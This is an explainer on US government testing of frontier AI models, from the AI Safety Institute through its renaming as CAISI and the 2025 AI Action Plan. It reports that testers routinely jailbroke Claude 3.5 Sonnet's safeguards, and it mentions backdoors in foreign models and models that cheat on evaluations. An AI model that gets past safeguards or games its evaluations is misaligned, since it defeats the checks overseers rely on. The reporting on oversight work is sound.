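# US government testing of frontier AI models since the 2025 AI Action Plan

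## What testing of frontier models did the US government do before mid-2025?

The US government tests frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, through a centre at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Department of Commerce's measurement and standards agency. The centre tests mainly for abilities that affect national security, such as breaking into computer systems or helping with work on dangerous pathogens, and does some of this testing before the developer releases a model. Companies take part voluntarily. The centre opened under President Biden as the US AI Safety Institute, and in June 2025 the Trump administration turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The administration kept the centre even though it had set out to undo Biden's AI policy. Much of the debate about the centre is over whether voluntary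 testing for national security is the most domestic oversight of AI that American politics will sustain.

### What an evaluation measures

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or how it behaves. Most of the government's evaluations measure capability, meaning whether the model can carry out a task useful to an attacker. Others measure safeguards, the training and filters that make a model refuse harmful requests. Testers try to bypass these with "jailbreaks", inputs that get the model to answer anyway.

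A common cyber evaluation, "capture the flag", takes its name and format from hacking competitions. The evaluators hide a flag, usually a random string of characters, in a target computer system, and the model has to find it. The US and UK AI safety institutes, as they were then called, describe the procedure in a technical report on tests they ran in 2024 (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024). The evaluators' software sends the model a description of the task and the available tools. The model writes out some reasoning and proposes a command. The software runs the command on an isolated virtual computer, adds the result to the record, and sends the whole record back for the next step, until the model finds the flag or runs out of steps. One UK prompt gave little more than the address where the flag was located and asked whether the model could find it. An attempt succeeds if the model produces the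 string. The evaluators often allowed ten attempts and counted a task as solved if one succeeded, because a real user could also check the result and try again.

For its biology evaluation, US AISI used LAB-Bench, a public set of 1,967 multiple-choice questions on practical laboratory research. In 108 of them, the model has to work out what went wrong with a laboratory procedure or suggest a change to it. Evaluators compare the model's score with that of PhD-level biologists. None of the questions are about weapons, but US AISI chose them because work with a dangerous agent would require similar skills, such as troubleshooting a protocol or manipulating a DNA sequence. The test is most informative when the model does badly. If the model matches the experts, evaluators still don't know whether its help would let a person succeed in a real laboratory. To find out, US AISI and UK AISI recommended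 experiments in which people do the laboratory work.

### An institute without powers

The institute grew out of Executive Order 14110, which Biden signed on 30 October 2023. The order (Federal Register, *Executive Order 14110*, 2023) gave the Secretary of Commerce, acting through NIST's director, 270 days to start work on benchmarks for AI capabilities that could cause harm, such as those in cybersecurity and biosecurity. It also required NIST to write guidelines for "red-teaming", the organised search for flaws in a system, often by people playing the attacker.

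The order's main concern was "dual-use foundation models". It defined these as broadly trained models with at least tens of billions of parameters that show, or could easily be modified to show, high performance at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. Its examples were helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, automating powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. A model met the definition even if its developer had added safeguards to stop users from exploiting these capabilities. The order also required companies to report large training runs to the government, a duty that later became separate from testing.

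Two days after Biden signed the order, the Department of Commerce (2023) announced that it would set up the institute at NIST to support the department's duties under the order, particularly evaluating the most advanced models. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo was in Britain that day for the first AI Safety Summit, where she spoke of evaluating the risks of "frontier" models, as Rappler's *US to launch AI safety institute* reported. She also promised a formal partnership with a sister institute that the British government was creating, which was renamed the UK AI Security Institute in February 2025. Husch Blackwell's *NIST Introduces the Leaders of the Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* reports that in February 2024 Raimondo presented Elizabeth Kelly as the first director and announced a consortium of companies, universities and other bodies to work with the institute. Kelly had helped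 to drive the executive order from the White House, and the consortium soon had about 280 members.

The institute could not make a company hand over a model or stop it from releasing one. "We're not a regulatory organization," Kelly said in July 2024 in a conversation at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, whose transcript is titled *The U.S. Vision for AI Safety* (2024). The institute had just published draft guidance on preventing the misuse of advanced models, with seven objectives and 21 best practices. Her interviewer pointed out that the guidance encouraged companies without requiring anything of them.

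Kelly's interviewer also asked why the government should test models at all if companies already want safe products because their customers do. Kelly replied that the stakes were very high and that the government knew things the companies didn't, since it could draw on defence and intelligence experts for cyber and on the health, energy and homeland security departments for biology. She added that laboratories and nonprofits were each producing their own standards and that somebody had to set a common one. These are reasons for a government to have skilled testers, but they don't settle whether a company should be free to decline the test. On that question, Kelly said that industry had "a real incentive to get this right" and was eager to cooperate.

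The cooperation took formal shape on 29 August 2024. NIST, in *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, announced a memorandum of understanding with each of two developers, OpenAI and Anthropic. The memoranda set up a framework for the institute to receive major new models before and after their public release, and for joint research on how to evaluate risks and reduce them. The institute also planned to suggest safety improvements to the two companies, together with its British partner. A month earlier Kelly had claimed commitments from all the leading frontier developers to work with the institute on testing, so two signatures were a modest start. (CAISI has since renegotiated both agreements.)

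In October 2024, Biden's National Security Memorandum on AI, a directive to federal agencies, made the institute the centre of the government's testing of advanced models (Department of Commerce, *Commerce Marks One-Year Anniversary of Historic Biden-Harris Administration Executive Order on AI*, 2024). It also cleared the institute to work with the intelligence agencies. The institute still had no authority over companies beyond what they agreed to.

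### The joint tests of late 2024

The first public results came on 19 November 2024, four weeks after Anthropic released the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In what was called a joint exercise, the American and British institutes ran separate tests of the model, compared methods, and gave Anthropic their findings before the release. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* covers biology, cyber, software and AI development, and safeguards. The British institute did not publish its biology findings. A second exercise covered OpenAI's o1, released on 5 December. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* appeared on 18 December and covers the same domains except safeguards. The table gives the main scores beside those of the best comparison model in each exercise.

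| Test | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (upgraded) | Best comparison model | o1 | Best comparison model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US: 40 public cyber challenges | 32.5% | 35% | 45% | 35% |
| UK: cyber tasks at "apprentice" level | 36% | 29% | 36% | 46% |
| US: improving machine-learning models (100% = best human improvement) | 57% | 48% | 48% | 49% |
| UK: software engineering | 66% | 64% | 50% | 67% |
| UK: general reasoning | 47% | 35% | 57% | 58% |

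In cyber, the testers found that models could handle beginners' work but little above it. The British institute graded its tasks by the skill a human would need. Sonnet solved 90% of the 29 tasks at the level of a technically minded non-expert and 36% of the 14 at the level of an apprentice with one to three years in the profession. No model solved any of the three tasks rated for practitioners or above. Sonnet's lead over its predecessor at apprentice level, 36% against 29%, amounts to one extra task. The only clear advance in either exercise was o1's on the American challenges, where it solved everything that any comparison model had solved, plus three cryptography problems that none of them had.

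In the biology tests, Sonnet fell well short of human experts on laboratory protocols, planning DNA cloning and reading scientific figures, and was about level with them on reading tables. It slightly outscored the experts on questions about DNA and protein sequences, but only after the testers gave it the kind of bioinformatics software that human participants could also use. Testing it without such tools would have understated how capable it would be when used by a working biologist.

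Sonnet did worst on the tests of its safeguards. The American testers tried publicly known jailbreaks, and in most cases the model gave answers that its safeguards should have prevented. The British testers, who also used private jailbreaks, could routinely get past the safeguards too. Both institutes noted that earlier research had found similar results for other companies' models, and that built-in refusals are only one of the measures a developer can take.

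The institutes themselves questioned how far their scores could be trusted. They had limited time with each model and spent far less on each task than it would cost to pay a person to do it, so a patient attacker might get more out of the same model. The version of o1 they received had trouble using tools, and although the testers adjusted their software to help it recover from errors, they said that a better-tuned version might have scored higher. Scores from the two exercises are also inconsistent. In November, Sonnet scored 57% on improving machine-learning models. In December, NIST listed the same Sonnet among the comparison models for o1, but the best comparison score on what looks like the same test was 49%. The American institute either left Sonnet out of that comparison or changed the set-up in between, so models should be compared only within one exercise.

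US AISI and UK AISI stated in their report that readers should not treat the results as an indication of whether a system was safe or fit for release. The institutes told the developer what they had found, and the developer decided whether to release the model. OpenAI noted in its safety document for o1 that both institutes had tested a version of the model, but it left out their results. The exercises also did not fully cover the order behind them, since none of the domains dealt directly with evading human control through deception.

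### The TRAINS Taskforce

The day after the Sonnet results came out, the institute announced a taskforce, Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS), to bring other parts of the government into the work. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists its first members, which came from four departments: Defense (with the National Security Agency), Energy (with ten national laboratories), Homeland Security (with its cybersecurity agency), and Health and Human Services (through the National Institutes of Health). The institute chaired the taskforce. Members were to lend experts and equipment, develop new evaluations together, and run joint risk assessments and red-teaming exercises on subjects including nuclear and biological security, critical infrastructure, and conventional military capabilities. Specialists from several of these agencies were already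 helping with the cyber and biology tests of o1.

Two months before Trump took office, NIST presented the taskforce as a way to keep American leadership in AI and to stop adversaries from misusing American technology. The Biden administration was already making the security case for testing that Trump's officials later made, alongside a broader case about safety and public trust.

### The loss of the founding order

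Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, Biden's order on AI, on 20 January 2025, his first day in office. The Trump administration's *Executive Order 14148* (2025) also revoked 77 other orders and memoranda, on subjects including climate, immigration and diversity. Trump told his advisers to review everything that agencies had done under all the revoked orders. A second order, which the Federal Register (2025) printed on 31 January, directed officials to identify any action under Biden's AI order that stood in the way of American "global AI dominance", and required agencies to suspend, revise or rescind it where the law allowed. It also gave the same officials 180 days to write an action plan for AI.

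Neither of Trump's orders mentions the institute. It remained at NIST, still chaired TRAINS and kept its two memoranda with the companies, but it had lost the presidential instruction it was founded to carry out. The National Security Memorandum was in doubt too, because Trump had ordered a review of all such memoranda issued under Biden. The institute also had no statute behind it. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who chaired the House AI task force, had joined an attempt in 2024 to establish and fund it through a spending bill. In February 2025, according to Brookings' *A technical AI government agency plays a vital role*, he promised to reintroduce legislation that would give it legal authority. Until Congress acted, the institute existed by a decision of the Commerce Department, which a new secretary could change.

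The people arguing over its future, and over federal AI policy generally, fall roughly into three groups, though many belong to more than one. China hawks prioritise competition with China and favour restrictions on it, especially limits on selling advanced AI chips abroad. Accelerationists want the government to clear obstacles to developing and selling AI, and the January 2025 order uses their language when it refers to "barriers to American AI innovation". Safety advocates want oversight of advanced AI, whoever builds it, because it could cause large-scale harm. An American model that could help a novice make a pathogen worries them as much as a Chinese one would.

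## What changed when the AI Safety Institute became CAISI?

It was unclear in early 2025 whether the institute would survive. Kelly, its director, announced in February that she was leaving, a month after NIST's director left. On Trump's first day in office, the agency that oversees the federal workforce had suggested that departments consider firing "probationary" employees. These are mostly new hires or people who have recently changed jobs, and they are much easier to dismiss than other civil servants, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *On the US AI Safety Institute* (2025). The institute was barely a year old, so it was likely to have many of them. When reports of firings at NIST followed, Jason Green-Lowe of the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, warned against "thoughtlessly crippling the only office protecting us against catastrophe" (Fortune, 2025). Howard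 Lutnick, the new Commerce Secretary, had given the institute's supporters some hope at his confirmation hearing, where he said he wanted the world to follow American standards.

In March 2025, before the institute was renamed, NIST issued new instructions to the scientists in the institute's consortium. NIST removed "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the list of skills it expected of members, as Smith (2025) pointed out in *AI Bias is Not Ideological. It's Science*, and asked members to give priority to "reducing ideological bias". It also dropped work on tracing the origin of content and labelling synthetic content, according to *Under Trump, AI Scientists Are Told to Remove 'Ideological Bias'*, a Wired report reprinted by EMEA Tribune.

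As late as 29 May, the administration planned to keep the word "safety" in the institute's name. Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025) cited a draft press release in which the renamed body kept largely the same responsibilities, including international work. Five days later, Lutnick announced the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

### The new mandate

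Lutnick presented the change as a break with the past. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" and promised that such standards would no longer limit innovators. He also promised that CAISI would keep commercial AI "secure to our national security standards". The next day, Paulo Carvão, a senior fellow at Harvard Kennedy School, called this language somewhat contradictory. The complaint was also odd because the institute had no power to censor or regulate anyone.

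CAISI stayed inside NIST, and the U.S. Department of Commerce made it industry's main contact in government and gave it six tasks. The old institute had followed a strategy that NIST published in May 2024, based on the principles that beneficial AI depends on AI safety and that AI safety depends on science. The institute was to develop standard measures for frontier models, improve testing methods and coordinate with other countries on reducing risks. The table compares CAISI's mandate with that strategy and with what the institute went on to do.

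| CAISI's mandate, June 2025 | The old institute | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Industry's main point of contact for testing and joint research | Central role in testing under Biden's October 2024 memorandum | Inherited |
| Guidelines and voluntary standards for AI security | Draft guidance on preventing misuse, as part of work on AI safety | Reworded |
| Voluntary agreements with developers and evaluators | Agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic | Inherited |
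| Evaluations of "demonstrable risks", such as cyber, biological and chemical ones | Tests of cyber, biology, software and AI development, and safeguards | Inherited, with a narrower emphasis |
| Assessments of foreign AI systems, their adoption and international competition | None | Added |
| Search for backdoors, covert behaviour and foreign influence in adversaries' systems | None | Added |
| Joint work with defence, intelligence and other agencies | TRAINS Taskforce | Inherited |
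| Opposition to "burdensome and unnecessary" foreign regulation, and US dominance of AI standards | Cooperation with other countries' safety institutes | Reworded, with a different aim |
| None | Consortium work on fairness and on labelling synthetic content | Dropped |

Most of CAISI's testing work carried over from the AI Safety Institute. The main additions concerned foreign AI, and they gave China hawks their own reason to support the centre. CAISI could compare Chinese models with American ones to show how close the competition was. It could also warn American companies against using a system if it found a backdoor, a hidden feature that makes the system misbehave when an attacker triggers it. Commerce also named the Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces export controls on advanced chips, among the bureaus CAISI would work with.

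Commerce narrowed the focus of testing to "demonstrable risks". Its examples are cyber, biological and chemical risks, and they leave out the evasion of human control, which Biden's executive order had included. CAISI could still study whether a model might escape its developers' control, since these are only examples, but a sceptical official could now argue that nobody had demonstrated the danger. The new list of partner agencies includes the intelligence agencies and the White House science office but leaves out the Department of Health and Human Services, which had belonged to TRAINS, even though biology is one of the named risks.

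The institute's international role changed most. In 2024 it was building a network of similar bodies abroad, partly to agree on how to reduce risks. CAISI was to "guard against" foreign rules that would burden American technology. It therefore has to test whether American models are dangerous and also argue that other governments should regulate them lightly. These duties could conflict if CAISI found a serious problem in an American model that foreign regulators also wanted to examine.

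In practice, CAISI kept working with the British institute, and the international network continued under a name that also leaves out "safety", the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The centre also kept its mandate when it was renamed a second time in autumn 2026, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). NIST kept the tasks almost word for word on its CAISSI page, mainly replacing "AI" with "SI".

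### What went with the word "safety"

Security work deals mainly with people who deliberately misuse or attack AI systems. Safety work also covers harm that nobody intends, such as a model behaving in ways its developer didn't want or a hiring system treating applicants unfairly. The new mandate includes no fairness work, and Commerce did not say that another office would take it over.

Testing changed less than the new language suggests. Neither of the institute's published exercises, on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, had measured bias, fairness or the spread of false information. That work had been part of the consortium's research programme, and most of the visible cuts to it came in March, before Lutnick's announcement. The exercises did include one domain missing from his list of risks, AI development.

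### The British renaming

Britain had dropped "safety" from its institute's name four months before the United States did. On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, told the Munich Security Conference that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. It would concentrate on weapons, cyberattacks and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse, and a new criminal misuse team would work with the Home Office, the interior ministry. The institute would not "focus on bias or freedom of speech", according to the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, although Kyle said its work "won't change".

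Ian Hogarth, the UK institute's chair, said that it had focused on security from the start. But *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic* (Meyer, 2025) points out that Rishi Sunak's government had also asked it to study how AI could manipulate public opinion or reinforce bias, and that it had invited grant applications on those subjects. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches AI's effects on society, warned that a range of harms might now go unaddressed. Andrew Dudfield of the fact-checking charity Full Fact told UKTN (2025) that the change was "another disappointing downgrade of ethical considerations in AI development".

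Kyle (2025) answered some of these worries in a letter to Chi Onwurah, who chaired the House of Commons science and technology committee. He wrote that other parts of his department were dealing with bias, through programmes such as the Fairness Innovation Challenge. He also told the institute to take a leading role in testing models "wherever they come from, open or closed". Meyer had reported that the institute no longer seemed concerned with AI getting out of control, but Kyle wrote that the government could not ignore the possibility of risks "from the models themselves" as well as from people misusing them. Lutnick's statement contains nothing similar.

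Britain had not been through the same political change as the United States. Its Labour government, in office since July 2024, had not been elected on a promise to undo its predecessor's AI policy. This weakens the idea that "security" replaced "safety" only because Republicans disliked the older word. Security is easier for a government to justify to voters and to its own defence and interior ministries, and it lets an institute avoid arguments about speech.

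American pressure may still have played a part. Three days before the Munich speech, Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that the future of AI would not be "won by hand-wringing about safety", a remark Axios (2025) mentioned alongside the British plan. Britain and the United States had also both refused to sign the summit's declaration. Meyer saw the renaming as part of a strategy of following Trump. The timing fits that view, but Kyle said the new name better reflected the institute's focus and what the public expected of it.

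### Reactions and the first months

Some supporters of the old institute were relieved. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI policy, issued a release by MacKenzie, *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. In it, the group's president, Brad Carson, welcomed "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name" and said lawmakers now had to give CAISI enough money and authority. Whitford (2025), in *New US AI center reflects change in branding, not role*, also saw little change in the work and attributed the new name to Republicans' habit of equating "safety" with burdensome regulation.

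In July 2025 CAISI looked for security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that can operate a computer on a user's behalf. It had early access to the system and continued testing after the release. It found two flaws that could have let a skilled attacker take control of the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that the company fixed them within one business day. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes a partnership that grew from early consultations into access at several stages of a model's development. Both companies had an interest in making the arrangement look successful, but finding the ChatGPT Agent flaws took expertise, so CAISI evidently still had skilled testers after the upheaval of the spring.

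Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House science office, wanted a bigger change. In July 2025 he told an audience of technology companies that the Biden administration had "hijacked" NIST and turned it into an agency for evaluating model safety. According to FedScoop's *Kratsios*, he objected in particular to "x-risk evals", meaning tests for threats to humanity's existence. He wanted NIST to go "back to basics" by developing the science of measurement and publishing standards, after which companies could run whatever evaluations they liked.

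CAISI did publish more on measurement. One of its reports, listed by NIST, recommends that evaluators state the statistical model they use to analyse their results, because this makes their conclusions more reliable. But CAISI did not leave testing to companies. Lutnick had told it to lead evaluations, and it was examining ChatGPT Agent in the month Kratsios spoke. The AI Action Plan, which the White House released the day before his remarks, gave CAISI more national-security testing to do, contrary to any hope Kratsios had that the government would stop testing models itself.

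Critics saw a loss of public oversight. Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka (2025), in *Renaming the US AI Safety Institute Is About Priorities, Not Semantics*, described a shift from long-term risk and accountability to speed and competitiveness. They linked CAISI's role as industry's main contact to a March proposal in which OpenAI asked the government to turn the institute into a "front door" for AI companies and to spare them a patchwork of state laws. They also analysed the 10,068 public comments on the planned Action Plan. Some 41% of the submissions from large technology companies favoured faster development with few restrictions, while about 94% of those from civil society put the public interest, responsible AI and safety first. The organised groups were far apart, but commenters are not a representative sample of the public.

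The worry about accountability has proved better founded than the worry about scrutiny, because CAISI kept testing American models but the public learned less about the results. In late 2024, NIST had published scores for Sonnet and o1. In September 2025, the three-paragraph notice *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) gave no scores and referred readers to the two companies' blog posts. Soon afterwards, CAISI published its own evaluation of models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer. The public now depended largely on American companies to disclose the results for their own models.

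Carvão and colleagues also asked what would happen to long-term safety research. Some of it continued as work on security or measurement. In December 2025 CAISI published advice on detecting when models cheat on evaluations, according to NIST's *CAISI Research Blog*. In January 2026 it asked companies how they secure AI agents, systems that can act on their own. The request was mostly about hijacking and other attacks, but MeriTalk reported that CAISI also wanted to address risks from "uncompromised models", which no attacker has tampered with.

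## What does the 2025 AI Action Plan say about testing frontier models?

On 23 July 2025 the White House published *America's AI Action Plan*, which Trump had ordered in January. It contains recommendations to federal agencies under three "pillars": innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security. Its signatories were Kratsios, David Sacks, who advised Trump on AI and cryptocurrency, and Marco Rubio, the national security adviser. The Plan is neither a law nor a regulation. AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan*, an entry in a database of AI laws and policies, classes it as applying mainly to the government. The force of each passage on testing depends on its verb and on who has to comply.

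### American frontier models

The plan's main passage on testing comes near the end, directly after three sections on export controls. In it the White House warns that the most powerful models may soon pose new national-security risks, including cyberattacks, new security vulnerabilities, and the development of chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons. It justifies testing American models on the grounds that, because the United States leads in AI, the risks in its frontier models are "likely to be a preview for what foreign adversaries will possess".

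Even a China hawk who trusts every American developer has a reason to want American models tested, because the tests could preview what Chinese models will later be able to do. This is a weaker argument for oversight than for testing, since an official who wants a preview needs to know what a model can do but doesn't need the power to delay its release. The argument also depends on the American lead. If Chinese developers caught up, CAISI could learn as much by testing their models directly.

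The first recommendation is that CAISI, with help from agencies that know about cyber and weapons, should "evaluate frontier AI systems for national security risks in partnership with frontier AI developers". It mentions developers only as partners. The White House did not define a frontier model, set a deadline, or specify whether CAISI should test before or after release. It also did not specify what should happen after an alarming result. If a developer declined to take part, CAISI would have to wait until the model was on the market and test it as a customer could. In a section on open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run, the White House said that whether and how to release a model is "fundamentally up to the developer".

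The plan also recommends that several agencies, including CAISI, the Department of Energy and the Pentagon, "prioritize the recruitment" of leading AI researchers. It recommends that CAISI build, maintain and update national-security evaluations with the security agencies and research institutions. The next section, on biosecurity, repeats the recommendation on evaluations word for word.

### Chinese models and adversaries' AI

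CAISI's instructions on foreign AI are more detailed. It is to work with the national security agencies to "evaluate and assess" the security flaws and "malign foreign influence" that could arise when American businesses use adversaries' AI, including in critical infrastructure. The passage also repeats the tasks on backdoors and international competition that Lutnick gave the centre seven weeks earlier. CAISI should also help the intelligence agencies collect and share information on foreign frontier projects.

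A separate recommendation, in a section on free speech, is for CAISI to research whether Chinese frontier models follow Communist Party talking points and censorship and, "as appropriate, publish" its evaluations. No other recommendation on testing models mentions publishing the results, so CAISI had no presidential instruction to publish evaluations of American models.

The plan does not ban foreign models based on CAISI's evaluations, so a company could keep using a Chinese model even after CAISI finds problems with it. Elsewhere, though, the plan calls for keeping adversaries' hardware and software out of the infrastructure that supports American AI.

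### Evaluation beyond the frontier

The White House also wanted an "AI evaluations ecosystem" covering AI in general. NIST is to publish guidelines that help federal agencies run their own evaluations, and to work with the Department of Energy and the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds academic research, to develop the science of measuring AI. CAISI is to hold meetings for agencies and researchers at least twice a year. Energy and NSF are to invest in testbeds, secure settings where researchers can try new systems, and Commerce is to convene NIST's AI consortium.

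One sentence in this section points towards regulation, saying that "over time" regulators should explore using evaluations when they apply existing law to AI systems. Steptoe, a law firm, thought CAISI's evaluations "could form the impetus for eventual regulations". The White House's wording is tentative, though, and regulators who followed it would be enforcing existing law.

The plan's research passages come closest to the older safety agenda. The White House acknowledged that engineers often cannot explain why a model produced a particular output, which makes AI hard to use where lives are at stake. It asked DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, to launch a programme with CAISI and NSF on interpretability (understanding how a model arrives at its outputs), control (keeping a system within its operators' limits) and adversarial robustness (resistance to deliberate attack). It wanted a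 forthcoming national research plan to prioritise the same subjects. It also proposed a hackathon in which academics would test AI systems for transparency and security flaws, among other things. This research could help prevent a model from escaping human control, but the White House justified it on defence and national security grounds.

The plan instructs NIST to revise its *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023), a voluntary guide to identifying and managing the risks of AI systems, to "eliminate references to misinformation, Diversity, Equity, and Inclusion, and climate change". The instruction doesn't call for any additions.

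### Where the Plan uses compulsion

The plan's passages on testing do not require American developers to submit models, report results or delay releases. Elsewhere in the plan, the White House was willing to use the force of law, writing that "America must impose strong export controls on sensitive technologies." The Commerce Department is to develop new controls on components of chipmaking machines, work with intelligence officials to stop the diversion of advanced chips, and explore location checks built into the chips. If allies sell what the United States withholds, the White House suggests using secondary tariffs and the Foreign Direct Product Rule, which extends American controls to foreign goods made with American technology. American chip companies also have to obey these measures, which are aimed at adversaries.

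The plan directs the White House budget office to work with agencies to revise or repeal rules that unnecessarily hinder AI, and to ensure that agencies consider a state's AI laws when awarding funding. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer-protection and competition law, must review investigations it opened under Biden to check whether they burden innovation. Testing by agreement was compatible with both the deregulation accelerationists wanted and the export controls promised to China hawks.

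Two provisions come closer to binding developers. The government is to buy frontier language models only from companies that keep them "objective and free from top-down ideological bias", though companies can avoid this condition by not selling to the government. Institutions with federal research funding would also have to buy custom DNA, which a malicious customer could use to make a pathogen, from suppliers that check both the sequence and the customer. The White House asked for enforcement of this requirement "rather than relying on voluntary attestation", but left the testing of AI models for biological risks to partnership with their developers.

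Part of the difference is that the government can attach conditions to research grants. But it can also attach them to contracts, as the White House did for ideological bias, so it could have made testing a condition of selling to the government, though it did not.

### What agencies had done by December 2026

White House officials expected to carry out the Plan within six to twelve months, according to Akin's *White House Issues Long-Awaited AI Action Plan and Accompanying Executive Orders* (2025). *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026), an audit by the Wilson Center, a Washington think tank, checked the status of 103 recommendations as of 27 August 2026. Agencies had completed seven, partly carried out 54 and were working on nine. The auditors could not verify the remaining 33 from public sources. Agencies made the most progress on recommendations they could meet by issuing a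 document.

In May 2026 CAISI announced new testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. These cover testing before release, which the Plan had left open. CAISI had also renegotiated its older agreements to reflect the Plan. But the agreements kept the Plan's cooperative approach, and CAISI listed "voluntary product improvements" among their benefits.

In slides for an advisory committee, NIST (2026) listed its work under the Plan's other recommendations, but some of that work did not fully match them. Under the instruction to convene agencies and researchers twice a year, it listed two public webinars run by its Information Technology Laboratory, although the White House had assigned the meetings to CAISI. The first webinar was about international AI standards. The slides also show that the National Institutes of Health still belonged to the TRAINS Taskforce, so the health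 department still had a role in testing even though Lutnick had left it off CAISI's list of partners.

NIST drafted guidelines to help agencies test AI themselves. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes one draft, a four-stage method for building tests suited to an organisation's needs. GovCIO Media's *One Year Later* (2026) reports that the General Services Administration, which handles much of the government's purchasing, opened a platform called USAi where agencies can try out models.

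DARPA announced its research programme, AI Forge, ten months after the Plan came out. It had held a workshop with eight frontier AI companies that January (DARPA, 2026). DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026) sets out 15 research challenges for university teams, and one aim is "maintaining meaningful human control over future, more capable AI systems". In late August, GovSignals' *About AI Forge*, a page on the programme's portal, listed 129 participating institutions but no active projects. By late November the organisers had drawn up a second list of nine challenges, including the control of AI systems that do research autonomously (GovSignals, *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security*).

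ExecutiveGov reported in December 2025 that CAISI was looking for experts to help with seventeen tasks under the Plan. But by November 2026 it had lost staff, had no permanent director and had stopped publishing its research, according to an Associated Press report that El Comercio published in Spanish as *Crece la preocupación por la seguridad de la IA en EE. UU*.

| Recommendation | Lead | Outcome by December 2026 | Source |
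|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluate frontier models with developers | CAISI | Three new agreements and more than 40 completed evaluations by May 2026 | CAISI |
| Assess adversaries' AI | CAISI | Published evaluations of DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.2 and, with the UK AI Security Institute, Kimi K3 by August 2026 | Wilson Center |
| Test Chinese models for Communist Party positions | CAISI | Work on DeepSeek by March 2026 | NIST |
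| Recruit leading AI researchers | Several agencies | Call for experts in December 2025; staff losses at CAISI by November 2026 | ExecutiveGov, El Comercio |
| Build and update national-security evaluations | CAISI | Cyber, chemical and biological evaluations under way by March 2026 | NIST |
| Publish guidelines for agencies' own evaluations | NIST | Drafts out for comment until 31 March and 6 October 2026 | NIST, ANSI |
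| Develop the science of measurement | NIST, Energy, NSF | Reports on statistical models and on agents that cheat in tests by March 2026 | NIST |
| Hold meetings at least twice a year | CAISI | Two webinars by another part of NIST scheduled for March and April 2026 | NIST |
| Invest in testbeds | Energy, NSF | NSF funding for testbeds in agriculture, transport and other fields by August 2026 | Wilson Center |
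| Convene the AI consortium | Commerce | New invitation to members, citing the Plan; redesign still ahead in March 2026 | NIST, NIST |
| Research interpretability, control and robustness | DARPA | Launch on 1 June 2026; no active projects in late August; second list of challenges by late November | DARPA, GovSignals, GovSignals |
| Hold an AI hackathon | Several agencies | No outcome in the one-year audit | Wilson Center |
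| Give the same research priority in the national research plan | White House science office | No outcome in the one-year audit | Wilson Center |
| Remove topics from the risk framework | NIST | Revision in progress in August 2026 | NIST |
| Enforce DNA screening by funded institutions | Not named | No new enforcement mechanism by August 2026 | Wilson Center |

The Plan's tougher promises had mixed results too. The Wilson Center found that by August 2026 the administration had not made major changes to Biden's controls on advanced chips. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that in November, criticism of how the administration had policed chip sales to China prompted a push in Congress for stricter controls. Deregulation moved faster. The White House science office asked for examples of burdensome rules in September 2025, and by January 2026 the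 Justice Department had a taskforce solely to challenge state AI laws.

### Early reactions and how they have held up

Several groups that wanted more oversight of AI liked the testing passages. Bullock (2025), of the Institute for Law & AI, listed the section on frontier models first in *Ten Highlights of the White House's AI Action Plan*. The Federation of American Scientists, a science-policy group, found "prudent recommendations" on biosecurity and cybersecurity and approved of the role the plan gives CAISI. Researchers at IAPS, a think tank that works on AI security, praised the plans for responding to AI incidents and securing military systems.

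Bullock also cautioned that the Plan's value would depend on the executive orders and agency work that followed. Partnership on AI, whose members come from companies, universities and civil society, also thought it was unclear how agencies would carry out many of the recommendations. Both were right to be cautious. The White House waited until June 2026 to issue Executive Order 14409, which asked companies to share powerful models with the government before release. The administration finished the voluntary testing framework under that order in August but had not published it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). By October, the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) was warning against accepting AI's high-stakes outputs on "institutional faith rather than verifiable evidence".

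Steptoe suggested that evaluations might lead to regulation, but by December 2026 they had not, and the administration was still relying on voluntary commitments. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that on 3 December, companies that had signed the White House accord, a September agreement on policing their own models, set dates for hiring outside auditors and putting internal controls in place.

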